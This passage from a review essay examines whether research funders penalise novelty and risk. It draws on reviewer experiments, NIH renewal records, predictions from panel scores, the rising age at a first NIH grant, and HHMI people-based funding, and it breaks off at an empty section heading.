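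Carson and colleagues estimate that replacing a simple average with the participants' preferences would change about 4 to 6% of funded projects, or about 10% with the specialists' preferences. However, only 9% of invited researchers took part, and their hypothetical choices show what scientists want rather than what works. The participants also had 30 scores to consider, whereas three reviewers typically read an NIH application closely. With so few reviewers, a wide spread may reflect little more than one unusually harsh or generous person.

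### Risk in mock reviews

Gallo and Schmaling directly tested how reviewers respond to risk. In *Peer review* (2022), they asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to imagine hearing a colleague summarise an NIH application, and to score it from 1 (best) to 9. Each reviewer scored a summary with no weaknesses and one of three riskier versions, in which the investigator was inexperienced, the approach was uncertain, or both. The approach was uncertain because it lacked pilot studies, according to their conference abstract, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*. All versions described the project's importance and innovation in the same way.

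Most reviewers gave the risky version a worse overall score than the flawless one. The share was 65% when the risk lay with the investigator, 79% when it lay with the approach and 88% when it lay with both. Risk did not change reviewers' typical scores for importance and innovation, but it reduced the influence of those scores on the overall score.

Scores also varied more for the riskier summaries, though part of this may come from the scale, since the flawless summary scored close to 1 and its scores had little room to vary. Reviewers' results on a personality test of openness to experience, which Gallo and Schmaling used as a stand-in for risk tolerance, did not predict the overall scores they gave.

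The main difficulty is that the risky versions offered no greater reward. Suppose a successful project is worth 10, and a missing pilot study cuts its chance of success from 90% to 50%. Its expected value falls from 9 to 5, so even a reviewer who is indifferent to risk should give it a worse score. To detect a risk penalty, an experiment would have to compare projects with the same expected value but different risks. Gallo and Schmaling show that reviewers react strongly to threats to a project's success, but they don't show whether that reaction is excessive.

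### A trial that scores risk and return separately

Bento and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a trial that addresses this difficulty. Reviewers in a real funding competition normally grade a proposal on four criteria and then give it an overall grade from C to A+. In the trial, some reviewers first list the project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10, and estimate its probability. They then fill in the standard form and cannot change their earlier answers. The researchers multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results to get the project's expected value.

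Suppose one project has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 4, and another has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 60% chance of one worth 3. Both have an expected value of 3.6. If reviewers consistently gave projects like the first better overall grades, that would be evidence of a risk penalty.

The plan covers 133 proposals, each with three reviewers on the standard form and one on the new form. The last reviewer to enter gets the new form, which could bias the comparison because late reviewers may differ from early ones, for example by being busier. The researchers also plan to compare a ranking based on three reviewers' average grades with one based on a single reviewer's expected values. These rankings would differ even if the form had no effect, because one person's opinion is noisier than an average of three. The scale of values could also understate large rewards, since a breakthrough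 can count for at most ten times as much as an outcome worth 1.

Data collection was due to end on December 8, 2025. Bento and colleagues last updated the registry entry two months before that date, and it contains no results.

### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Real money | Novelty | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Yes | Measured from new keyword pairs | Not measured |
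| Lane and colleagues | Yes | Not compared across proposals | Not measured |
| *Choose Your Moments* | No | Not measured | Not measured, but the spread of reviewers' scores varied |
| Gallo and Schmaling | No | Same in every version | Varied, with no extra reward |
| Bento and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Reviewers estimate outcomes and their odds |

No experiment has tested novelty and risk against each other, since only Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty and only Gallo and Schmaling varied risk. Reviewers might dislike novel proposals because they seem risky, or dislike unfamiliar ideas even when they are safe, and these problems would need different remedies.

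None of the four completed experiments followed the projects to see which succeeded, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers who marked down the most novel proposals in the endocrine competition were mistaken. The experiments also could not cover ideas that applicants chose not to submit, and none included the live discussion that precedes an NIH vote. Studies of real decisions, such as NIH's decisions on grant renewals, reflect that discussion, but the researchers cannot choose who reviews each proposal.

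## What the records of funding decisions show

Because funders rarely release rejected applications, most studies of real funding decisions cover only the grants that won.

### Risk and grant renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, asked which R01 grants NIH renewed. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles and 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. A cycle runs from one competitive review to the next, and NIH renewed the grant after 45% of cycles. Azoulay and Greenblatt judged how risky each cycle was from the papers that acknowledged the grant, and assumed that a risky project stays risky when it comes up for renewal.

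The researchers used four measures of risk. "Extreme tail outcomes" is the gap in citation percentile between a grant's most and least cited papers, so a grant with papers at the 95th, 60th and 20th percentiles scores 75. "Disruption" is the percentile of the grant's most disruptive paper on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing its references. "Pivoting" is the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. "Standing out" is the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same institute, study section and year.

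The comparison adjusts for the investigator's career age, degree, gender, citations and earlier NIH funding, and for the institution's NIH funding. It also adjusts for the year, the length of the cycle, and the institute and study section, so it mostly compares grants reviewed by the same panel. Another version also adjusts for the number of papers and the standing of the journals that published them. The table shows how many percentage points lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the least risky tenth.

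| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Fall after also adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A fall of 9.5 points is about a fifth of the average renewal rate. Adjusting for publications more than halves the gap on the two measures that depend on citations. This may overcorrect, because a risky project can lose its renewal by producing fewer or less prominent papers. The same adjustment widens the gap for pivoting, so differences in output don't explain why investigators who changed direction did worse.

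The result for disruption is less regular than the others. The tenths for this measure are based on all papers in PubMed rather than on the other grants. Most of the gap reflects high renewal rates among the least disruptive grants. The most disruptive grants did better than those just below them, and after adjustment for publications, the top tenth did slightly better than the middle.

The penalty appears across NIH's institutes, has stayed roughly stable over time, and is no smaller at a grant's second or third renewal.

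### Risk inferred from results

A panel deciding on a renewal can see what the grant has produced, and the measures of risk are based on the same papers. This makes it hard to separate a penalty for taking risks from a penalty for disappointing results. For example, a grant whose papers all reach about the 90th citation percentile counts as safe on the first measure, but one more paper that nobody cites would make it one of the riskiest. A panel that only rewarded consistent quality would seem to be penalising risk.

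This objection applies less to pivoting, because investigators choose a topic before they know the results. Azoulay and Greenblatt also compared the abstract of the original proposal with the investigator's earlier papers to check whether the proposal had announced a change of direction. The penalty for pivoting was about the same whether or not it had. Panels were apparently less willing to renew grants even when an earlier panel had approved the change.

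Some of these investigators may not have applied for renewal, since a scientist who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt cannot see who applied, but they argue that most did, because 35.9% of the grants in their 2015 data were renewed, close to the 34.5% success rate that NIH reported for renewal applications. But a success rate counts applications, and some grantees apply more than once, so the two figures could be this close even if other grantees never applied.

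The data also exclude every proposal that NIH rejected at the start and grants that produced no papers, which are the most complete failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty is probably larger than their estimate, because the first panel may already have turned down the riskiest work. That is plausible, but renewal panels may treat risk differently from first panels because they judge a record rather than a plan. In a summary for Brookings (2023), Azoulay urged NIH to repeat the analysis with its internal records, which include unfunded applications.

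Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. In a sensitivity test, they found that unmeasured differences between grants could account for the whole penalty only if they mattered at least as much as the measured ones.

In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as choosing in advance to work on a project whose possible outcomes are wider or less well understood than those of the alternatives. They still report a penalty on all four measures. The new definition fits pivoting well, but investigators cannot choose extreme tail outcomes or disruption, which depend on how other scientists later cited the work.

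### Novel work was renewed more often

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. This share averaged 7 to 8%. Grants with more novel papers were renewed more often, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty barely changed the risk penalty.

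Their measures of risk and novelty overlap little. Novelty has a correlation of 0.32 with pivoting, 0.16 with standing out, and close to zero with the other two measures of risk. Their example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The proposal went against decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly simple to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself.

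Azoulay and Greenblatt found a reward for novelty, while Boudreau and colleagues, using a similar keyword measure, found that reviewers marked down the most novel proposals. Both findings may hold because Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty in proposals, before the work was done, and Azoulay and Greenblatt measured it in published papers, which may leave out novel ideas that failed. NIH panels may like novelty that has already worked and still be wary of it in a proposal.

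### Whether the risk penalty is excessive

Some penalty could be sensible, since a project likely to fail may not be worth funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that panels penalize risk more than this would justify. They reasoned that funders should tolerate more risk where they know least, as with new investigators and novel subjects, because they have more to learn. Instead, the penalty was larger for new investigators than for established ones. It seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. For more novel research, the penalty was larger on two measures, pivoting and standing out, but not clearly different on the other two. The revised abstract therefore says only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for such research.

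A careful panel could produce the same pattern without being too cautious. When reviewers know little about an investigator, a disappointing grant should change their opinion a lot, while the same result from someone with 30 years of good work should change it only slightly. If the risk measures partly capture disappointing results, new investigators will show the larger penalty.

The other test draws on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If panels demand more from risky grants than from safe ones, the risky grants they renew should turn out better on average. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited the papers from renewed grants, as a sign of practical value. Riskier grants had more patent citations on all four measures. But the relationship reversed for extreme tail outcomes once they adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity.

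Comparing the averages of safe and risky grants can mislead, because a panel's standard applies to the weakest grant it accepts. For example, a panel might renew any grant with an expected value of at least 5, whether safe or risky. If the safe grants that pass are spread evenly between 5 and 6 and the risky ones between 5 and 15, their averages will be 5.5 and 10, even though the panel held both to the same standard. A fair test would compare grants that only just won renewal. Patent citations are also a poor measure of research whose value lies in changing what other scientists think. The main test also takes risk and patent citations from the same papers, so a single famous paper can raise both.

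### Who applies and who wins in a Swiss scheme

A Swiss study includes rejected applications, though it measures the novelty of the applicants rather than their projects. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examines all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation scheme in which teams of established scientists propose collaborative breakthrough research. The foundation funded 114 of them, or 45%. Its committee, which knew who the applicants were, graded applications from 1 to 6, with 6 the best.

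Ayoubi and colleagues call a scientist novel if a paper he or she published in the previous three years cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. At least 20 other papers had to cite the same pair within the next five years, which excludes odd combinations that few researchers took up. The committee therefore could not have known who would count as novel, since most of those later papers did not exist yet.

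After adjustment for the team's record and the type of project, applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower than other applications and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded. The unadjusted funding gap was smaller. Novel scientists led about 35 applications and won about ten, a success rate of roughly 29%, compared with 47% for everyone else. Teams in which more than two-thirds of the members were novel were 32 percentage points less likely to be funded than teams with no novel members, but teams with up to a third showed no clear penalty. Committees may welcome a novel scientist on a team when conventional colleagues lead it.

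These estimates depend on few cases. When Ayoubi and colleagues required 25 later papers instead of 20, the number of applications with a novel leader fell from about 35 to 28, and the penalty for having one became statistically weaker. Novel scientists were most common in the teams with the lowest and highest grades. That would fit a committee that found such teams either excellent or very poor, but only 22 applications received the top grade.

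The study also provides evidence on self-censorship. Ayoubi and colleagues compared the applicants with 15,121 scientists at Swiss universities who never applied. Novel scientists made up 17% of applicants but 5% of the others. Much of this difference arises because novel scientists published more and had more funding. After adjustment, they were still about 15% more likely to apply, so the prospect of lower grades did not keep them away. However, Sinergia advertised for breakthrough research, so it may have attracted people whom an ordinary scheme would put off. Those who did apply may also have held back their boldest ideas.

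In an article about the study, Ayoubi and Pezzoni acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the committee's caution was justified. They add that the Swiss funder has since made its demand for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

### NIH support for work on recent ideas

Packalen and Bhattacharya's *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020) applies their measure of novelty, the age of a paper's ideas, to NIH funding. It shows that papers using newer ideas were more likely than others to have NIH funding, but that NIH supported papers on the very newest ideas less often than papers on ideas that had been around longer. Bhattacharya became NIH's director in 2025.

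Part of the delay could arise without any dislike of new ideas. A scientist who reads about a new technique needs time to write an application, wait for a decision and do the experiments, so a paper published soon after the technique appears is unlikely to come from a grant that proposed using it. Laboratories can use existing grants for such work, which shortens the delay but probably does not remove it.

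The overall preference for newer ideas may be a side effect of NIH favouring basic science, which uses newer ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2018) calculated in *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?*, an earlier version of their study, that if NIH had supported basic and clinical work at equal rates, it would also have supported novel and traditional work equally. This explanation fits less well with the reward for novelty that Azoulay and Greenblatt found, because they compared grants within the same study section.

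Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that NIH became less likely over several decades to fund work on the most recent advances. The risk penalty in renewals did not grow in the same way, which is another reason to treat novelty and risk separately.

### What panels look for

NIH staff can analyse applications that outsiders don't see. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) used more than 123,700 R01 applications from 2010 to 2013, when reviewers still scored five criteria separately. The score for approach, which covers the methods and their feasibility, was the main predictor of the overall score, followed by significance. Innovation, another of the five criteria, was not one of the main predictors. The scores don't prove that doubts about feasibility drove the decisions, because a reviewer who dislikes an application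 as a whole may mark down its approach, since flaws in method are the easiest to point to.

Observing panels gives some idea of how such scores arise. Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, sat in on 75 panels over three years, in eight competitions run by five national, Nordic and EU funders, and interviewed 82 panel members. Individual panellists paid more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential and preferred certain outcomes to uncertain ones. Discussion tended to strengthen both habits, as can happen when people who already lean the same way talk to each other.

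Funders' rules affected how panellists judged proposals. Panellists searched harder for faults when the instructions equated a top score with the absence of faults. When few proposals could win, they tended to see their job as rejecting applications and looked for reasons to eliminate them. Oxley observed this directly in panel meetings, while van den Besselaar and colleagues had inferred the same pattern from the wording of review reports.

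The effect of discussion is harder to reconcile with NIH's records, in which scores worsened only slightly on average after panels met. Both findings can be true if discussion makes reviewers more negative about some proposals and more positive about others, or if the European panels worked differently. Observers also cannot rerun a meeting under different rules, and competitions with low success rates may differ in other ways from those with high ones.

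Interdisciplinary proposals face a related problem. *Partial and particularistic* (Oxley, 2025) found that panellists tended to assess only part of such a proposal and to favour their own field's way of thinking. Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists were harsher on work close to their own, but they studied a single medical competition. The two findings may also be compatible, since a reviewer can share a proposal's general approach while finding many flaws in its details.

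### Whether panel scores predict results

Panels' caution would be easier to defend if they could predict which projects would succeed. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether they can in a 2015 paper, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, and compared grants reviewed by the same study section in the same year. They adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution to see whether reviewers knew more than a CV would have told them.

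Panels' scores predicted results. A percentile score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. It was also associated with 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents, so panels had some ability to recognise important work as well as reliable work.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored at the 20th percentile or better, since few grants with worse scores could win funding by then. Within this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score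 of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score 10 points worse went with a considerable average drop of about 96 citations. But the standard deviation of citations across the full set of grants was 574, so a drop that is visible across thousands of grants is nearly useless for choosing between two of them. Fang and colleagues add that part of this relationship may be spurious, because citations per paper rose over the decades while paylines became stricter. Li and Agha avoid that problem by comparing grants within the same year.

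A smaller study cited by Fang and colleagues, of 1,492 grants at NIH's heart institute, found no correlation between percentile scores and papers or citations, even after adjusting for many other factors. Another, of just over 400 renewal applications at the general medical sciences institute, found no correlation between scores and the number of papers. A sample of 400 could easily miss a relationship as weak as the one in Fang and colleagues' data, though a sample of 1,492 would be less likely to.

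All these studies cover only funded grants, which makes scores look less informative than they may be. Suppose percentile scores had a correlation of 0.3 with results across all applications, and the relationship were a straight line. Let *r* be that correlation and *k* the spread of scores among funded applications as a fraction of the spread among all of them. The correlation among funded applications would be:

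*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

If a funder supports the top fifth of proposals, *k* is 0.2 and the correlation falls from 0.3 to about 0.06. Panels could therefore be fairly good at removing weak proposals even if their scores look almost random among the proposals they fund. That ability does little to help an applicant at the 12th percentile when the payline is the 10th, because Fang and colleagues' results concern that range.

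Adding the rejected applications would not solve the problem, since they would produce fewer papers for lack of money. Li and Agha restricted their study to funded grants for this reason. About 1% of the grants in their sample had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and NIH staff had funded them anyway. In this small group, grants with worse scores received more citations, the reverse of the usual relationship. The staff had evidently chosen well among proposals that panels disliked, but they did not choose at random, so their success does not show how the rejected proposals would have done.

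## The rising age at first independent NIH grant

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk in NIH grant renewals was larger for new investigators than for established ones. New investigators now typically win their first major NIH grant in their early forties, about seven years later than in 1980. Some critics think this makes research more cautious, because NIH shuts out young scientists when they are most open to new ideas. There is fairly good evidence that early-career scientists use newer ideas than their seniors. The evidence that NIH panels caused the delay, or that a late start makes scientists avoid risk, is much weaker.

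### The age series

*The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average age of first-time NIH grantees rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 41.6 in 2008. The average for all NIH investigators rose faster, from 39.0 to 51.1. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) cites older NIH figures for scientists with PhDs, who won their first grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. Projections at the time put the average for 2016 at 48 or even 54, but the rise slowed and then stopped. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives a mean of 43.1 and a median of 42 for fiscal year 2025, and the median has been 42 or 43 every year since 2021.

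NIH prefers the median because a few people who win their first grant very late pull up the mean. Comparing the mean for 1980 with the latest median therefore understates the rise by about a year. The list of grants that count as equivalent to an R01 has also grown, from the R01 and three similar grants in NIH (2008) to ten types now, including several that go mainly to younger scientists. In 2025, first-time grantees averaged 44.1 years old if they won an R01 and 40.1 if they won an R35, which supports a scientist's whole research programme rather than one project. The R35's share of first grants rose from 10% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, while the overall mean age fell by 0.8 years. If the mix of grants had stayed as it was in 2024, the mean would have fallen by only about 0.4 years.

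Young scientists make up a much smaller share of NIH grant holders than they used to. Matthews and colleagues report that 36% of NIH investigators were under 37 in 1980, and less than 5% by 2008. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues (2021) found that the share of National Cancer Institute (NCI) R01 holders aged 44 or younger fell from 47% in 1990 to 21% in 2016. By that year, people aged 65 or older held 10% of the grants, and their number had grown about sixfold since 1994. These shares depend on both how long older scientists keep their grants and when newcomers arrive, so they would have shifted even if the age at first grant had stayed the same.

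### Why first grants come later

Most of the delay in getting a first grant occurs before scientists first apply. Among NCI grantees with PhDs, the median time from the degree to the first R01 rose from 6 years in 1990 to 12 in 2016. Antman and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the increase to the period before the first application. Slower PhDs explain little of the rise in age at first grant. *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly* (Blau and Weinberg, 2017) found that the average age at completing a science PhD rose from 30 in the 1970s to about 33 in 1993, then declined slightly.

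Later faculty appointments account for more of the rise. The average age of newly appointed medical school professors rose from 34–36 in 1980 to 37.5–40 in 2004, depending on their degree. This delay of roughly four years is more than half of the six-year rise in the age at first grant between 1980 and 2008. Academic jobs had become scarce. Matthews and colleagues report that 55% of US bioscience PhDs had a tenure-track post within six years of graduating in 1973, compared with 15% in 2006.

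Later retirement by professors may be one reason for the scarcity. Since 1994, federal law has barred universities from making professors retire at 70, but researchers disagree about how much this mattered. Blau and Weinberg estimate that lower retirement rates account for 8% of the rise in the average age of American scientists between 1993 and 2008, and the ageing of the whole US workforce for 13%. They attribute most of the rise to the ageing of the large baby-boom generation. In *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* (2018), Ghaffarzadegan and Xu estimate that late retirement explains about half of the ageing of university faculty. They also compared universities in states that ended mandatory retirement early with those where it ended only with the federal change, and estimate that ending it cut hiring by 16 to 23%.

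The estimates differ mainly because Blau and Weinberg treat hiring as independent of retirement, while Ghaffarzadegan and Xu limit the number of posts. A department with 30 posts, whose professors stay 30 years on average, can hire one person a year. If they stay 36 years, it can hire only five people every six years, a fall of 17%. Blau and Weinberg also include scientists outside universities, whom the 1994 change did not affect directly.

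Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, emphasise a hiring boom in the 1960s. For each person who left a US chemistry department, three joined in the 1960s, 1.4 in the 1970s and fewer than one in the 1980s. In their simulation, the slowdown in hiring alone explains about half of the rise in average faculty age from 1965 to 2005, later entry alone explains 26%, and later retirement alone explains 6%. Later retirement and the hiring slowdown together explain about 80%, because professors began to retire later just as the many professors hired in the 1960s reached their sixties.

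These estimates concern the age of the workforce, not the age at first grant. Late retirement can delay a first grant only indirectly, by leaving fewer jobs open. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu found that the ages at which universities hired people changed little between 1995 and 2010, so late retirement may have reduced the number of newcomers more than it delayed them.

The delay added by competition on past achievements is harder to measure. In the four years that Antman and colleagues compared, NCI applicants of all ages had similar chances of funding. Older scientists won more grants because many more of them applied, with eight times as many applicants aged 65 to 69 in 2016 as in 1990. But *NIH initiatives to overcome age bias in grant offerings* (Yirka, 2017) describes a study by Levitt and Levitt, which found that success fell for scientists under 46 and rose for those over 55. Levitt and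 Levitt measured success as the share of faculty who held an R01, so scientists who never applied lowered their figure but not NCI's. A track record could also matter even if applicants of all ages have equal chances, because young scientists may wait to apply until they have enough publications, in which case competition would delay their first application.

### Whether older scientists avoid new ideas

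Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, measured the novelty of 20 million biomedical papers by the age of the ideas in them and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. However, according to The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas*, they classed researchers by how long they had been active in the field, which is career stage rather than age. If career stage is what matters, a late start only postpones the years when a scientist is most likely to try new ideas.

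Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to use new ideas. In biomedicine, this usually means that a student or postdoc did the work in a senior scientist's laboratory. Packalen and Bhattacharya conclude that their results strengthen the case for funding young researchers. But the finding on teams also supports funding senior scientists who hire young ones, which is roughly what NIH already does.

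Studies of great discoveries also show a smaller advantage for young scientists than their reputation suggests. The economist Benjamin Jones, whose work Fons-Rosen and colleagues review, found that major achievements are most common in mid-career. Nobel laureates at the end of the 20th century had done their prize-winning work about six years later in life than those at the beginning. Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, scientists need longer to reach the frontier of their field. On this view, large grants to younger scientists could go to people who still have much to learn.

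Matthews and colleagues studied 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010. They found that 61% had published the prizewinning work before the age of 42, the average age of a first-time NIH grantee in 2008. This doesn't establish that young scientists are more likely to make breakthroughs, because they did not account for how many scientists were working at each age. If most scientists are young, most breakthroughs will come from young scientists regardless of whether age matters.

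Cui and colleagues used the disruption index in a 2026 *Science* paper, which reported that scientists become less likely to write highly disruptive papers as their careers progress and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement. Larrègue and Gingras reply in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) that the results show only that younger researchers have different citation habits. In the same data, Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of disruptive papers. The evidence on retirement is also thin. American papers cited older work than British ones after the rule changed, but the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in only two of the years studied.

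Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) used the same index in *The Longevity of Innovation* and also found that disruptiveness declined over a career. But scientists who kept moving into new fields were about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists were at the start. If the index is valid, a scientist's habits may matter as much as career stage.

Citation counts give mixed evidence on how scientists' work changes with age. In a study of 13,680 Quebec professors, Gingras and colleagues found that the average impact of a professor's papers fell until age 50 to 55, but the number of highly cited papers each professor wrote kept rising until retirement. Such averages can overstate how well scientists perform late in their careers, because weaker researchers tend to leave early. The University at Albany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* describes a biomedical study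 in which an average researcher's late papers drew half to two-thirds fewer citations than their early ones. All these studies measure new terms, citations or output, so they provide little evidence on whether older scientists choose riskier or safer projects.

### How a late first grant could discourage risk

Scientists who wait longer for their own grant spend more years on a supervisor's research. Postdocs need the supervisor's support to get a job, so they have a reason to keep to the supervisor's questions, and they may have built their reputation on those questions by the time they are independent. But a supervisor's grant can also support unusual work. Matthews and colleagues traced the funding of 45 American laureates and found that seven had done their early prize-winning work on an NIH grant held by someone else. Carol Greider was about 24 when she began publishing her prize-winning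 work, as a student on Elizabeth Blackburn's grant.

Scientists who win a first grant then face pressure to win another. Many universities require an R01 or its equivalent for tenure and promotion, according to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, and a laboratory usually needs a second grant to survive. Antman and colleagues found that about 41% of scientists who won their first NCI grant in 1992, 1997 or 2002 held one six years later. The share was 26% for those who started in 2007 and 34% for those who started in 2011. Of the 2011 group, 45% had applied for another R01 from NIH without success. Three-quarters of those who still had R01 funding had won a new grant rather than a renewal, so a failed renewal does not have to end a career if another proposal succeeds.

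A failed project is more dangerous for an investigator with one grant than for one with several. Suppose each grant independently has a 50% chance of leading to further funding. An investigator with one grant then has a 50% chance of losing all funding, while one with three has a 12.5% chance. An established investigator with several grants can therefore take a risk that could close a newcomer's laboratory.

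This pressure would exist at any age, since a scientist who won a first grant at 36 would face the same problem at 41. Starting late makes it worse only if older newcomers have more to lose, perhaps because they have less time to recover from a failure or change careers. A direct test would compare how often similar scientists who won their first grants early and late changed research direction afterwards.

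### NIH's early-career policies

In 2009, NIH began giving special consideration in review and funding to early-stage investigators, scientists who are within ten years of their final degree or clinical training and have not yet won a substantial NIH grant. NIH had already started to favour new investigators more broadly, and Matthews and colleagues report that their share of grants recovered from 23.9% in 2006 to 29.5% in 2009. Antman and colleagues think the 2009 policy stopped the time to a first R01 from rising further, but in their data the rise had begun to level off by 2005, so the policy cannot explain all of the change.

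The ten-year limit also excludes many of the people who wait longest. The share of NCI's new grantees with PhDs who won their first R01 within ten years of the degree fell from 65% in 1996–2002 to 46% in 2010–2016. Antman and colleagues suggest extending the limit to 12 or 13 years, though they acknowledge this could raise the age at first grant.

Some institutes have gone further. NCI set a more generous payline for early-stage investigators, and in 2018 it introduced an award that gives the strongest of them up to seven years of funding. The longer term delays the competition for a second grant, so the award addresses the pressure on newcomers more directly than a policy that only helps them win their first. At NIGMS, NIH's general medical sciences institute, 234 of the 293 early-stage investigators who won a first major grant in 2021 received an R35 (NIGMS, 2022).

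NIH as a whole supported 1,587 early-stage investigators in 2023 but only 1,144 in 2025 (NIH, 2026). The number of applicants rose 14% over the same period, while up-front payment reduced the number of grants. The table shows the percentage of applicants who won at least one new R01 or equivalent grant. These rates are higher than NIH's success rates because they are based on people rather than applications.

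| Applicants | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage investigators | 29.8% | 18.9% |
| New investigators past the ten-year limit | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Previous grantees about to lose their NIH funding | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| Established investigators with continuing funding | 31.9% | 19.6% |

Early-stage investigators now win grants at almost the same rate as established ones, but newcomers who have passed the time limit for early-stage status succeed about half as often. Part of that gap is probably due to weaker applications, since the strongest scientists tend to win a grant before reaching the limit. Between 2023 and 2025, the median age at first grant hardly changed while the number of first-time grantees of all kinds fell by 30%, so a stable age does not show that a first NIH grant has become easier to get.

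In February 2026 NIH listed its measures to support early-stage investigators. It prioritises their applications for funding, reviews them separately from those of established investigators, and has included their needs in a new agency-wide funding strategy. It also says that its simplified review framework, under which reviewers no longer score the investigator, helps newcomers. It promises to prioritise the Katz Award and the New Innovator Award, which encourage early-career scientists to take on riskier projects. The number of scientists whose first major grant was a New Innovator Award, which is part of NIH's high-risk programme, fell from 90 in 2022 to 41 in 2025.

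## Funding people: Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

An investigator who depends on one NIH grant may lose the laboratory if a risky project fails. People-based funding reduces this danger by selecting researchers on their own merits and supporting them for several years without tying the money to a specified project. The best-known example is the Investigator Program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation that funds biomedical research in the United States. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) estimate that joining the programme roughly doubled a scientist's output of very highly cited papers. It is less clear how much of this increase came from the terms of the funding rather than the extra money or HHMI's skill at picking scientists.

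### How the contracts differ

The table gives the terms as the study describes them.

| | NIH R01 | HHMI |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Three to five years | Five years for most |
| First review | As strict as later ones | More lenient than later ones |
| After a failed renewal | Funding ends | Funding continues for two years |
| Feedback | Written critiques of uneven quality | Questioning by leading scientists, and annual meetings |
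| Changing direction | Limited by the approved project | Allowed and encouraged |
| Money | About $225,000 a year in direct costs (2007) | A much larger research budget |

To apply for renewal, HHMI investigators submitted five papers from the past five years and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of scientists from outside HHMI. Half of them published at least 25 papers in their first five years, so they could leave their failures out of the five they submitted.

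Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the first review was lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. An investigator's output hardly affected the result of the first review. At the second, each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, compared with about two for a paper of any kind. NIH renewed grants after only 45% of the cycles that Azoulay and Greenblatt studied, though their data cover ordinary investigators as well as elite ones.

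HHMI's terms have since become more generous. HHMI now appoints investigators for seven years and can renew their appointments indefinitely. They stay at their universities but become HHMI employees, with full salary, benefits and a research budget. The support comes to roughly $11 million per term, according to Caltech's *Two New Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigators Named*, or about $1.6 million a year. After a failed review, HHMI guarantees two more years of salary and an unchanged laboratory budget, according to its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can instead ask for a final term of up to five years.

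HHMI applicants must have held their first independent faculty position for at least seven years. HHMI now holds the competition every five years, and the next one opens in September 2027, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*. Applicants still have to describe their research. At a UC Davis Health workshop, HHMI-funded scientists advised them to describe two or three broad directions, each about the size of an R01 grant, rather than list specific aims.

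### Why tolerating failure can encourage exploration

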